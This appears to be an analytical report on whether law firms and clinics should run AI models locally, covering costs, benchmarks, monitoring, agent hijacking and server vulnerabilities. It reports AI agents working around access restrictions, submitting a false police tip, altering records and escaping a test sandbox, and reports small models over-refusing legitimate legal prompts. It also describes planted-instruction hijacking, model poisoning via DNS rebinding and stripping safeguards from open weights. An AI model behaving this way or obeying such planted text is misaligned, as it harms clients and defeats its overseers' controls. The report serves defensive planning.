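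A strict rule against provider-run AI could increase the risk to client information. Sakalas writes that when a firm blocks public chatbots, its lawyers are typically using them on their own phones about a month later. Sakalas sells the approved alternative and gives no data, but the claim is plausible. Suppose 60 lawyers at a firm use a vendor-run service with zero data retention (ZDR), and the firm replaces it with a slower, less capable local model. Forty-five switch to the local model, and 15 go back to personal accounts on their phones. Fewer lawyers now send client information outside the firm, but those 15 send it to a consumer service that may keep the text or train on it. If each of them creates more than four times the risk that a user of the old service did, the firm's clients are worse off.

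The numbers are invented, and a regulator who wants to require local models would need real ones. The risk per user could easily be more than four times as high, given how the judge in the Heppner case treated Anthropic's consumer terms. The number of lawyers who stop using the local tool depends mainly on how good it is, and a firm can reduce that number by checking what its staff do instead of relying only on prohibitions.

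### What would show that the duty causes a move

Even a complete count of local models in law firms and hospitals would not show why those organisations adopted them. Testing whether the duty of confidentiality was the reason would require comparing cases where pressure from that duty differs but price, quality and access are the same.

The summer of 2026 almost provided a test of whether the duty of confidentiality drives the choice of local models. On 9 June, Anthropic's new retention rule ended zero retention for customers who wanted its newest models, and Willing reports that regulated organisations in finance, healthcare and law were unable to adopt them. Anthropic exempted eligible customers in September. If the duty drives the choice, regulated firms should have used local models more during those months and less afterwards. But the government's order came four days after the rule,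 so a rise in June could equally reflect fear of losing access.

Comparing businesses that had zero retention with those that never did could separate the effects of the retention rule from those of the government's order, because the order affected everyone but the rule changed nothing for the second group. If firms with zero retention turned to local models more sharply than similar firms without it, that would be good evidence that confidentiality mattered. Researchers would need to compare changes in each group's use, not just levels, because firms that negotiate zero retention were probably more cautious from the start. Cloud companies that rent out machines for open-weight models hold some of the data, but they would not have data on models that run in an office.

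American accounting firms would allow a cleaner test of whether confidentiality law leads organisations to choose local models. Section 7216 of the tax code restricts what a firm may do with tax return information but does not cover most of its other client files. A firm pays the same prices, has the same IT staff and faces the same risk of losing a provider for both kinds of file. If many firms ran a local model for returns and a vendor's service for everything else, the legal restriction would be the obvious explanation. Researchers could similarly compare hospitals in German states that require a reason for outsourcing with comparable hospitals in states that do not.

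Surveys could help if they asked firms where the model runs, who can read the records and which kinds of file go into the model. Firms' stated reasons for their choice are less reliable, because protecting clients sounds better than saving money. Researchers could learn more by asking firms with a local model whether they would switch to a provider that offered zero retention at the same price, and asking firms that use a provider what they would do if zero retention ended.

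## How well local models do professional work, and what they cost

A firm that keeps client files on its own machines is limited to the AI models those machines can run. The best open-weight models come close to the best commercial ones, but they are far too large to run in an office. A small practice has to choose among much smaller models, which run on computers that cost up to about €20,000. These models handle several routine tasks well, particularly after training on examples of the task, but their results on harder legal and medical work are mixed.

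### Three months behind, on machines few firms own

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap between open-weight and closed models in days. He took each open-weight model's score on an index that the testing company Artificial Analysis designed for comparisons over time, and looked up when a publicly available closed model first reached that score. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score, 368.

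The lag grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open-weight model. Kimi's lag was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months on its own index.

The gap may be wider in professional work than these figures suggest. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks written some time after January 2025, found that open models lagged by four to six months on tests with public questions, but by eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can tune a model to public questions but have never seen a law firm's files, so the private tests are probably the better guide.

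Size is the bigger obstacle for a small office, because a computer has to hold the whole model in memory to run it at a useful speed. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters (Moonshot AI, *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*), which take up about 5.6 terabytes at two bytes each (问舟, 2026, *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*). Quantisation, which stores each parameter less precisely, can cut that to about 1.4 terabytes. The CCBE says that halving a model's size this way leaves it close to the original on most tasks, while cutting it to a quarter causes a moderate loss of quality.

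Even at 1.4 terabytes, Kimi would fill fifteen of the graphics cards that the CCBE prices at about €8,000 each. The cards alone would cost about €120,000, and the workstations that the CCBE describes hold four each. Running the most capable models as fast as a commercial provider does would have cost about €6 million in 2025, plus around €50,000 a month for electricity. Renting cloud machines is usually much cheaper than buying hardware, but less private.

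### What each budget buys

The CCBE's price estimates date from September 2025 and leave out installation and labour.

| Budget | Machine | What it runs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | An office computer with 8 to 16 GB of memory | Small chat models; at 16 GB, a model with 14 billion parameters at 2.5 tokens a second |
| About €2,000 | A dedicated computer with 128 GB of memory and inexpensive graphics cards with 24 GB of their own | Text models with 20 to 40 billion parameters, at a comfortable speed |
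| About €8,000 | One Nvidia RTX Pro 6000 card with 96 GB, added to a suitable computer | GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI; the 14-billion model at 114 tokens a second |
| About €20,000 | A server or workstation | Models with 235 to 671 billion parameters, slowly, or GPT-OSS-120B for several people at once |
| €350,000 and up | Data-centre equipment | The largest models, but not in an ordinary office |

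The CCBE considers anything below 5 tokens a second too slow for a conversation, while 20 tokens a second is faster than an average lawyer reads. An old office computer can therefore summarise a document overnight but is too slow to chat with comfortably.

Memory prices doubled during 2025, so the €2,000 machine may cost noticeably more now, but the models that fit on it have improved a great deal. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, reported in August that Qwen 3.8 27B, a model with 27 billion parameters, scored 52 on Artificial Analysis's main index. That equalled OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and was one point below an open-weight model with 753 billion parameters. Compressed to half a byte per parameter, Qwen 3.8 27B takes up about 14 GB and fits easily on the €2,000 machine, though it would probably score a little lower. Even so, a firm that gave up on small models in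 2025 has good reason to try again.

Buying hardware rarely saves money. *HARISSA* (Alkiek, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a study of small local models, puts the price of a frontier model at $50 per million output tokens. At one dollar to the euro, €8,000 buys 160 million tokens, or about 320,000 pages. Buying a card looks much worse against cheaper hosted models. Willison lists DeepSeek V4 Flash, which has 304 billion parameters, at $0.27 per million, so the same money would buy almost 30 billion tokens. An RTX Pro 6000 running at the 215 tokens a second quoted by the CCBE would need more than four years of continuous use to produce that many.

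These sums exclude what providers charge for input, which matters when lawyers upload long files. They also exclude the firm's electricity and the wages of whoever looks after the machine. A small practice that buys the card would usually be paying extra for confidentiality or independence.

### A hundred-page file

In an example from the CCBE, a lawyer wants a model to search a 100-page case file, which comes to 50,000 tokens at about 500 tokens a page. The CCBE expects the RTX Pro 6000 to take two minutes to read the file. The card would need only five seconds at the 10,000 tokens a second given in the example, but that speed applies to exchanges of about 2,000 tokens. After reading the file, the card would produce the answer at less than 10 tokens a second. A one-page summary would therefore add at least 50 seconds, and the lawyer would wait about three minutes. Colleagues using the machine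 at the same time would slow it further.

Three minutes is tolerable for one summary, but the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, can cause more trouble. In the tests by Kucherenko and colleagues, Qwen 3 ran with a default window of 40,960 tokens. The 100-page file would overflow that by about 18 pages before the model wrote anything. The firm can often raise the limit, but a longer window needs more memory. If the software drops the overflow and nobody notices, the summary may leave out a witness's retraction and still look complete. Some languages also need more tokens for the same text. The CCBE's sample sentence takes 35 tokens in English and 53 in Hungarian, so a Hungarian file of the same length might come to 75,000 tokens.

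For files of this size, the CCBE suggests splitting the text and having a search program pass only the relevant passages to the model. This works for finding what a witness said about the delivery date, but less well for finding a contradiction between pages 12 and 87, because the search has to retrieve both passages before the model can compare them. Kimi K3.1 Pro accepts about a million tokens and could take the whole file at once, but the firm would have to rent the machines to run it.

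### Checking citations with a small model

A small model trained for a narrow legal task can match hosted models on it. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) uses CaseHOLD, a test built from American court opinions. Each question shows a passage that cites an earlier case, with the description of what that case decided (its holding) left blank. The model picks the missing holding from five candidates. Demir added "none of these" as a sixth option to every question, and in 1,670 of the 5,314 questions replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case. A lawyer checking citations faces the same problem, since the right authority may not be on the list.

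Demir then trained two versions of Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with eight billion parameters. One learned to copy the option probabilities given by Jev, a hosted model that scores options instead of writing text. The other learned from the correct answers. Each version used 10,000 training questions and took about 90 minutes to train on one workstation graphics card.

| Model | Runs | Correct | Chose a holding when none was right | Chose "none" when the right holding was there |
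|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | Locally | 43.6% | 21.8% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on Jev's probabilities | Locally | 63.8% | 31.2% | 24.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on correct answers | Locally | 74.9% | 38.1% | 7.2% |
| Jev | Hosted | 63.9% | 30.1% | 26.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Hosted | 78.4% | 37.8% | 4.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | Hosted | 62.1% | 67.1% | 2.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Hosted | 56.5% | 81.1% | 2.6% |

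The copy performed almost exactly like Jev. The version trained on correct answers beat all ten hosted models in the study except Gemini 3.8 Flash. The comparison favors this version, because the hosted models had no training on this test, ran with little or no reasoning and were not their developers' strongest. But the comparison is still realistic, because a law firm would often use a cheap hosted model for this kind of bulk checking.

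The model was useless for the task until it was trained. The training material was public, so a firm could train a model on published opinions and then run it on its own confidential drafts. The saving in fees would be negligible, because Jev charged 3.5 cents per thousand questions.

No model in the table is safe to rely on alone. The best local version chose a wrong holding in more than a third of the cases where none of the choices was right. Demir found that accepting Gemini's answer only when a second hosted model agreed reduced wrong citations from 18.4% to 9.4% of questions, but also sent more questions to a person unnecessarily. A trained local model might serve as the second check, but Demir did not test that combination.

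### Refusals in a batch

Small models can also refuse legitimate work. Kucherenko and colleagues found that some refuse more often when the prompt states a legal role, and that the size of the effect varies sharply by language. On harmless test prompts in French, a sentence presenting the user as counsel at a national supreme court raised Llama's refusals of prompts about sex from 9% to 56%, and Apertus's refusals of prompts about violence from 2% to 32%. In German, the same sentence raised Apertus's refusals of prompts about violence only from 1% to 2%. The researchers adapted the sentence from prompts that a supreme court uses.

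A lawyer who asks a model one question will see if it refuses and can rephrase, but refusals are easier to miss in a batch job. A program that extracts facts from judgments overnight might record every refused paragraph as containing no facts. A bilingual firm therefore has to test a model in each language it works in and count the empty results.

### Medical questions and dental notes

A small model gives better answers if it reasons at length first, but on local hardware this can be too slow for a doctor between patients. Alkiek and colleagues tested Qwen 3.5 with four billion parameters on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. It got 78.8% right when it answered directly, taking about 10 seconds per question, and 86.2% when it reasoned first, taking 81 seconds.

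The HARISSA method trains the model so that its internal calculations predict whether an answer is correct. The model first answers directly, and the system scores the answer. If the score is low, the model reasons at length and answers again. If the new score is also low, the system gives the question to a person. Without that last step, the method answered 85.7% of questions correctly in an average of 33 seconds.

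Handing questions to a person removed about a third of the remaining errors. Out of 1,000 questions, the system would pass 87 to the doctor and answer the other 913, getting about 97 of those wrong, or roughly one in nine. The doctor would also have to check the answers the system was confident about.

Using a larger model improved accuracy more than the method did. Qwen 3.5 with 27 billion parameters got 88.4% right in 30 seconds without reasoning at length, so moving up to the €2,000 machine may help more than making better use of a model that fits on a laptop. The researchers calculated all these times for a data-centre card, so times on office hardware would differ. They also didn't test a hosted model, and the exam questions listed possible answers, which doctors don't get when they see patients.

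Chuang, Mody and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Prompting Small Language Models for Privacy-Sensitive Clinical Information Extraction*, tested how well local models extract 19 kinds of information, such as medicines, allergies and gum disease diagnoses, from free-text dental notes. They assumed that such notes cannot leave the institution, although HIPAA does not require this. Dentists marked up 1,200 notes from one institution. The researchers used 200 to write prompts and train the models, and the other 1,000 to test them.

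About 95% of the items extracted by the best model, Qwen2.5 with 14 billion parameters, were correct. But it found only 79% of the 6,013 items the dentists had marked in the test notes, so it missed more than 1,200. It performed worst where meaning depended on context. For example, the models confused a patient's own illness with a relative's, and a medicine the patient was taking with one that caused an allergy. Finding 79% of the items may be good enough for research on thousands of patients, but not for a warning system meant to catch every penicillin allergy.

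Before extra training, F1, a score that combines accuracy and completeness, ranged from 0.33 to 0.78 across the ten models that finished the test. Extra training raised the best model to 0.86 but lowered another from 0.62 to 0.02. Two public leaderboard scores were a weak guide to how the models would rank, and a small test on the clinic's own notes predicted the order much better. The study used older models, and newer ones may do better. The researchers did not compare any of the models with a hosted one, so the study cannot show how much accuracy a clinic loses by using a local model.

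### Where the gap matters

Much routine office work does not need a frontier model. The CCBE estimates that an ordinary processor is enough to transcribe recordings, make simple changes to a draft and extract clauses from contracts, and that a modest graphics card is enough to summarise a hundred documents. Searching a file of 200 to 500 pages needs a better card, but one that still fits the €2,000 budget. These estimates are not test results. The merger memo does not need a frontier model either, because it is short, the model only has to restate what is in it, and the lawyer who wrote it will spot a mistake at once.

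The gap between local and provider-run models matters more when the lawyer doesn't know the answer. A lawyer who asks which precedents support an antitrust argument needs a model that knows the law or can search for it, and may not notice what the model missed. The lawyer can send part of that work to a provider without the client's facts, if the question can be worded so that it doesn't identify the client.

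Long tasks widen the gap because errors accumulate. Suppose an agent takes 50 steps to review a data room (the documents a buyer inspects before a merger), and every step must succeed. If it gets each step right 99.5% of the time, it finishes correctly in about 78% of attempts. At 98% per step, it finishes correctly in about 36%. Two models that seem equally good at answering single questions can therefore differ greatly as agents.

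Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models reach tasks of eight to twelve hours about four months after closed ones, and that either kind can do shorter tasks. This is generous, because the underlying measure is the length of task that a model completes half the time. The ranking also depends on the task. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of agents that work through typed commands, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 65.7%, according to 问舟, ahead of GPT-6 Astra's 58.2% and just behind Claude Opus 5.5's 66.4%. But no small office can run Kimi K3.1 Pro. A practice with a €2,000 machine should give a local agent only short jobs and have someone check the result of each step before the next one begins.

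## What monitoring is lost when the model runs in-house

When a practice checks every step of its local agent's work by hand, it does some checking that a provider would otherwise do for it. Providers block harmful requests, look for suspicious patterns, suspend accounts, warn customers about stolen logins, notice agents that exceed their instructions, and report faults to the model's developer. A hospital or law firm that runs its own model can do most of this, but only for its own users and only if it assigns someone to do it.

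| What a provider does | Can a firm do it in-house? | Tools and staff | What the firm cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks single requests | Yes | A downloaded classifier; someone to set its rules | New kinds of misuse that other organisations have met |
| Links patterns across accounts | Only among its own users | Stored prompts, software that reads them together, an analyst | The same attacker at work elsewhere |
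| Suspends users | Yes, its own | A separate login for each person; an administrator | Whether the person carries on with another copy of the model |
| Warns of stolen logins | Yes, often with better information | Login records and staff rotas; someone to phone the user | The same thief's other victims |
| Notices agents that exceed their instructions | Yes, if it records what they do | Narrow permissions, a log of actions, a person to approve risky steps | The same fault in other organisations' copies |
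| Passes faults to the developer | Only by reporting them | Someone who can describe a fault without client details | Whether anyone else has reported it |

A firm that already has zero data retention (ZDR) loses less monitoring by moving in-house. It mainly gives up the classifiers that check each request as it arrives, unless it has accepted customer-held monitoring.

### What a firm can rebuild

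Those classifiers are the easiest part to replace. Meta and OpenAI, among others, publish classifiers that anyone can download and run beside a local model. A law firm should look for requests that could harm its clients rather than copy a public chatbot's rules. For example, it could flag a request that pulls up files from the other side of an information barrier. A hospital could flag a nurse who asks for summaries of 200 patients on a ward where the nurse does not work.

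Reading the alerts doesn't have to take long. At an error rate that would give a 2,000-person firm 50 false alarms a day, a 30-person clinic would get fewer than one. Knowing whether the classifier catches real misuse is harder. Suppose one clinic in a hundred has a case of misuse each year. A provider with 10,000 such customers would see about 100 cases a year and could improve its software after each one, while a single clinic would wait 100 years on average for its first. The clinic can partly make up for this by having someone send a fake harmful request every month to check that the alert arrives.

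A firm that runs its model in-house loses a provider's ability to spot patterns across organisations. Suppose a criminal sends 300 law firms the same email, with a hidden instruction for any AI agent that reads it. If 40 of the firms use one provider that keeps records, the provider may see the same instruction 40 times in a morning and can protect all its customers. A firm with its own model sees it once, among hundreds of other emails.

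A firm is better placed than a provider to spot a stolen login, because it knows more about its staff. If someone uses a partner's account to ask about remote access at three in the morning, the firm can check whether the partner is on holiday and telephone to ask. But each person needs a separate login, because if everyone shares one password for the AI machine, the firm cannot tell an intruder from a colleague.

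In-house monitoring is also less independent. A provider can suspend a managing partner's account as easily as a trainee's, but the administrator of a local model works for the managing partner and can usually switch the monitoring off. Large firms can assign monitoring to a compliance department that doesn't report to the people who run the server. Small practices have no such department, so their monitoring protects clients much better from outsiders and junior staff than from the owner.

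### Agents that go too far

An agent can harm a client without anyone intending it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, and worked around restrictions to reach data behind a token or a fee. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic calls most of these behaviours "persistence", meaning that when Claude cannot finish a task as given, it works around a restriction instead of stopping.

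The equivalent in a clinic might be an agent that needs a blood test result, finds that its access has expired, and uses another doctor's open session. The result would be correct, and the breach would be easy to miss. Anthropic's case studies also cover agents that alter records, hide a change to code or mislabel a transcript. Someone who checks only the finished work would probably not notice any of these.

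A month before the October report, Anthropic had assessed four incidents that were more serious, in which Claude models broke into real systems during hacking tests. Anthropic thought such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, when nobody has told the model to carry out an attack. That seems reasonable for break-ins, but persistence is a milder fault that can occur without such an instruction, so professional firms should expect to see it.

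A firm can control an agent more tightly than a provider can, because it owns the systems the agent uses. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that monitors the company's own test agents for attempts to escape. It blocks any attempt it detects before the agent can carry it out, ends the task and alerts a person. A law firm could build a cruder version with a list of permitted actions. For example, the agent could be allowed to read one folder and write to another, and any other action would stop the task and email a named person. This would probably take a programmer a few days to set up and wouldn't need a permanent security team, but someone would have to respond to the emails.

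### How open-weight models resist misuse and planted instructions

In-house monitoring matters more if the model is easy to manipulate into acting against its user. The main danger for a professional is that an attacker plants instructions in a document or email that the agent reads. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) calls this agent hijacking. The attacker may want the agent to send out the user's sensitive data or run harmful code. Lawyers are unusually exposed because they spend much of their time reading documents from people who oppose their clients.

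CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is the most useful recent evidence on how well open-weight models resist such attacks. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out in June. In CAISI's tests, publicly known hijacking attacks never succeeded against it. With attacks CAISI tailored to each model, GLM-5.2 was harder to hijack than the other open-weight models but easier than the closed American ones. An earlier CAISI evaluation found DeepSeek's models more vulnerable than the leading American models, which should concern the Chinese hospitals that installed DeepSeek if their agents read outside documents.

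In CAISI's tests of deliberate misuse, GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests, but it never refused when working as an agent on ten tasks that involved turning software flaws into working attacks. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones. CAISI adds that people who run an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, no matter how well the model resists clever prompts.

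In these comparisons, CAISI ran GLM-5.2 without filters on servers it rented, but tested the American models with the safeguards that ordinary customers get, including their developers' classifiers. This is close to the choice a firm faces between local and provider-run AI. But some of the gap may come from the providers' filters rather than the models, and a firm could narrow it by adding its own filters.

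A small practice cannot rely on GLM-5.2's results, because CAISI needed data-centre chips to run it. The models that fit on a €2,000 machine may be easier to hijack. Limiting what the agent can do is safer than relying on the model to resist planted instructions. If an agent has no internet connection and can write only to a single folder, a planted instruction cannot make it email the merger memo. The instruction could still make the agent leave a clause out of its summary, so a lawyer should read the important documents from the other side in full.

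There is less evidence on the newest open-weight models. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which CAISI carried out with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), covers how well Moonshot AI's model hacks rather than how well it resists misuse. In August the American security firm Frontier Security reported that Kimi K3 had escaped from a British government environment for testing hacking skills, according to The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026). *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* (Ticong, 2026) describes the resulting dispute over whether the model's guardrails or the test environment's configuration was to blame. A firm that runs its own agents gains little from settling such a dispute, since it both chooses the model and builds the environment.

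### Whether private use adds any risk

Releasing a model's weights creates the public danger that critics of local deployment worry about, which is that people will use the model to plan attacks with nobody watching. Anyone can download the weights, and AISI points out that people can then remove the model's safeguards and run copies on private systems where nobody can monitor them. It noted in 2025 that removing the safeguards is also quick and cheap. A clinic that uses its copy to write referral letters therefore adds almost nothing to the danger.

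This argument is convincing for small models, which run on an ordinary computer, but weaker for the largest ones. Most criminals would rather steal access to a machine that can run Kimi K3.1 Pro than buy one. A hospital group that runs a model of this size without monitoring who uses it could end up supplying computing power to an attacker.

The argument also applies only to the danger to strangers. An employee who wants to sell patient records gains little from downloading a model at home, because the records are at the hospital. The hospital's model may already have access to them and be able to find every patient with a particular diagnosis in seconds. The availability of the weights elsewhere also doesn't make a faulty agent on a law firm's server any less dangerous to the firm's clients. Firms that run models in-house can therefore reasonably spend less on detecting people who want to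 build bombs and more on detecting unusual access to their own files.

### Records that nobody reads in time

Complete records do not ensure that anyone will find a problem quickly. On 18 July 2026 Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 make up and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, one of which was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that Claude submitted a form there that began "I may have information regarding this case". Claude claimed to have seen someone matching a description near the scene. Anthropic's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit submitting forms.

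Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 October. The tip had gone to spam, so no detective saw it, but the police still called the delay unacceptable. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026), Anthropic shut down the process responsible, added a validation step for future tests, and turned off internet access in all internal testing until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

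The hacking incidents took even longer to find. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three break-ins. That search missed some transcripts, and a fourth break-in, from January, was not found until August. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, had Claude review the 9.2 million it flagged, and found no other case as serious.

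Few law firms have Anthropic's expertise, but they have far less to search. If 200 people each send 25 requests a day, and each exchange averages 2,000 tokens, the day's traffic comes to 10 million tokens. At the speeds the CCBE gives for an €8,000 graphics card, a local model could read that in under 20 minutes every night. Deciding what to look for takes more effort. Anthropic's rules for the web task did not cover forms, and a law firm might similarly omit a rule that an agent should never file anything with a court. The firm could start by listing actions that affect people outside it, such as sending, filing, paying and deleting, and have someone check those actions every day.

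### The firm's own logs

All of this monitoring needs records, which create a new store of confidential material. They may be more convenient for a thief than the files themselves. A law firm's documents are spread over thousands of folders with different permissions, while its prompt log holds short summaries of the most important ones in a single place. An agent's log is riskier still, because it may contain a copy of every page the agent opened. If the agent reviews a data room for a merger, its log may hold the same documents without the data room's access controls.

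A firm can avoid this by logging nothing, but then it loses most of its ability to spot stolen logins and faulty agents. A better option is to record who used the model, when, on which matter, which files an agent opened and which addresses it contacted, but not what anyone wrote. The firm can then notice a login at an odd hour or an agent that opened the wrong folder, though not someone who spreads a harmful plan over several innocent-looking questions. Such plans are probably a small part of a professional firm's risk.

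The firm can then keep the two kinds of record for different periods. If it deleted everything after 30 days, it would have no trace of a fault like the Philadelphia tip when it looked on the 72nd day. If it kept the text for 30 days and the list of agents' actions for a year, it would still know that the agent had submitted a form to the police, though not what the form contained. For the few actions that affect outsiders, it makes sense to keep the text as long as the list, since the firm may need it to correct a mistake or report it to a regulator.

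Even a list of actions is confidential, because the name of a matter and a burst of late-night activity can reveal that a deal is close. The firm should store the log on a different machine from the model, so that an intruder who takes over one doesn't automatically get the other. The administrator who runs the model should not be able to alter the log, and opening the stored text should require at least two people. A solo practitioner cannot arrange most of this. For them, a short log on an encrypted disk and an agent that cannot reach the internet are probably the best available protection.

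## Who finds and repairs faults in a self-hosted model

A firm that notices a fault in its own AI system also has to repair it. The system consists mainly of a model, which is a large file of numbers called weights, and serving software, which loads the file, accepts prompts and returns answers. When the serving software has a flaw, its developers usually publish a corrected version, but the firm has to install it. When the model itself is at fault, its developer cannot recall the copy that the firm downloaded, and the firm needs new weights, further training or a filter around the model.

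A vendor that runs the service finds and repairs faults for its customers. *Unlocking the Weights*, advice from the American law firm Cooley, lists the work an organisation takes on when it hosts a model itself, including access controls, maintenance, monitoring and vulnerability management. A firm that runs a model on a rented cloud machine takes on most of this work too.

### Flaws in the serving software

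Ollama is a free program that runs open-weight models on an ordinary computer. In May 2026 the security firm Cyera disclosed a flaw in it called Bleeding Llama. *Ollama Bleeding Llama and Windows Auto-Update RCE* (NewMaxx, 2026) reports that an attacker without a password could use three requests to copy parts of the program's working memory, including other users' conversations. In a law firm, these might include a memo that a lawyer had just summarised.

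Ollama's developers had released the repair on 25 February, 69 days before the disclosure. A practice that updated every month was therefore protected from the flaw before the attack became public in May, but one that had installed Ollama in January and not updated it since was still vulnerable.

Ollama's automatic updater for Windows also had flaws that could let an attacker run programs on the computer. On 10 May these flaws had no repair, and NewMaxx advised users to turn automatic updating off. Windows users therefore had to install the repair for the first flaw by hand.

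Firms sometimes get much less warning. Faisal's *Critical llama.cpp Flaw Lets Attackers Run Code on AI Servers* (2026) reports that the developers of llama.cpp, the engine inside many local AI tools, repaired a critical flaw on 24 November, two days before it was disclosed. The flaw was in an optional component that spreads a model over several machines, so most small offices would not have been running it. In October, The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026) described a flaw that had no repair in LMCache, an add-on that speeds up model servers. Users could only block access to the component or stop using it.

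*vLLM Patches Unauth Memory DoS in 0.25.0* (Ferris, 2026) describes a flaw that let outsiders use up the memory of vLLM, a program that serves a model to many people at once. A clinic hit by this attack would lose its AI for a while, but the flaw as described does not reveal patient records.

Keeping the server off the internet prevents most, but not all, of these attacks. NVIDIA's NemoClaw, a tool for running AI agents, could leave Ollama on a Windows computer open to requests without a password. The Hacker News' *A Malicious Webpage Could Poison Your Local AI Model Behind NVIDIA NemoClaw* (2026) explains how a web page could exploit this through DNS rebinding, which makes a browser treat a machine on the local network as part of the page's own site. The page could then plant lasting instructions in the model. A lawyer who opened the page once might get distorted summaries for the rest of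 the year. NVIDIA repaired the flaw in August after researchers demonstrated the attack, according to eSecurity Planet's *NVIDIA Patches High-Severity NemoClaw Flaw After Model-Poisoning Demo* (2026).

### Servers open to anyone

Ollama normally accepts requests only from the computer it runs on, but changing one setting opens it to the internet. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a joint study with the scanning company Censys, looked for such servers over 293 days and found 175,108 of them in 130 countries. The number open at any one moment was much smaller. The researchers saw 36% of the servers only once, while 13% accounted for nearly 76% of all sightings.

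About 48% of the servers reported that their models could use tools, such as other programs or file systems. If such a model can search an organisation's documents, an attacker may not need to break into the server. They can ask the model to summarise the project roadmap, to use one of SentinelLABS' examples. At a law firm, they could ask which clients are planning acquisitions.

Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* that a scan by the security firm Rapid7 on 10 November found 7,675 open Ollama servers. On 4,209 of them (54.8%), the list of installed models contained signs of access by outsiders. For example, 1,817 servers held models that someone had loaded from a bare numerical internet address. Germany had the most open servers, with 1,306.

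The scans give different totals, partly because they count different things. Cyera estimated in May that about 300,000 Ollama servers were reachable, far more than Rapid7 found. Censys counted 267,915 servers exposing any kind of AI-related software in July, up 63% in nine months, according to *Three In Four Exposed n8n Servers* (Hinton, 2026). The largest group ran n8n, a program that connects AI models to services such as Google Drive and stores the passwords for them. Censys could identify the version on 89% of the n8n servers, and 76% of those had at least one critical flaw.

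None of these counts shows how many servers belong to lawyers or doctors. More than half of the servers in the SentinelLABS study were on networks that include home internet providers, so hobbyists probably own many of them. But a solo practitioner may use the same kind of connection and has no IT department to notice the wrong setting.

### ToolShell, and who had to repair it

The ToolShell attacks of July 2025 reached only copies of SharePoint on customers' own servers, as Microsoft's *Customer guidance for SharePoint vulnerability CVE-2025-53770* (2025) confirms.

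Microsoft's regular July update had only partly closed the holes, so customers who had installed it were still vulnerable when the attacks began. Microsoft published its warning on 19 July and had new updates for every supported version by 21 July. Customers then had to install the update, replace the server's cryptographic keys and restart the web server on every machine. If they only installed the update, an attacker who had already copied the keys could get back in. SMU (2025), a university in Texas, used the hosted version and could tell its staff and students that they were not exposed.

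The SharePoint case shows how much work a vendor saves its customers, but a model server in a small office is easier to protect than a SharePoint server. Many organisations make SharePoint reachable from the internet so that staff can open documents from anywhere, but a model that summarises leases for three people in one office does not need to be reachable from outside.

### Less time to install repairs

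By 13 November 2026, the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 software flaws published that year. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites another count of 48,150 for all of 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to researchers and companies that search code with AI. Attackers have continued to exploit about 1.4% of published flaws. A small practice needs to follow only the flaws in the few programs it runs.

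The time available for updating matters more than the total number of flaws. In the first half of 2026, the median time between a flaw's publication and the first known attack was 80 days, down from 120 in 2025, according to VulnCheck. But 23% of exploited flaws were attacked on or before the day of publication. Updates may also help attackers. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that the company's researchers think criminals may be using AI to compare a program before and after an update to find the flaw it repaired.

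Attackers can act quickly once flaws in self-hosted software are published. OpenEMR is free software for patient records that many medical practices run themselves. After publishing a batch of flaws in it on 8 November, VulnCheck put vulnerable copies online as decoys. Baines (2026), in *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege*, reports that the first attacks came the next day. Within four minutes, one attacker had read a decoy's database password and planted a test file to check whether the server would run it. OpenEMR isn't an AI tool, but a clinic that keeps its records there might well connect a local model to them. The decoys don't show how many real clinics suffered the same attack.

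On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI. It found nothing new in the weaknesses they exploited, and said good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). But it warned that attackers could now find an unprotected API in minutes. A week later it advised organisations to expose less to the internet and to install fixes within hours (KBY Technologies, 2026, *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*).

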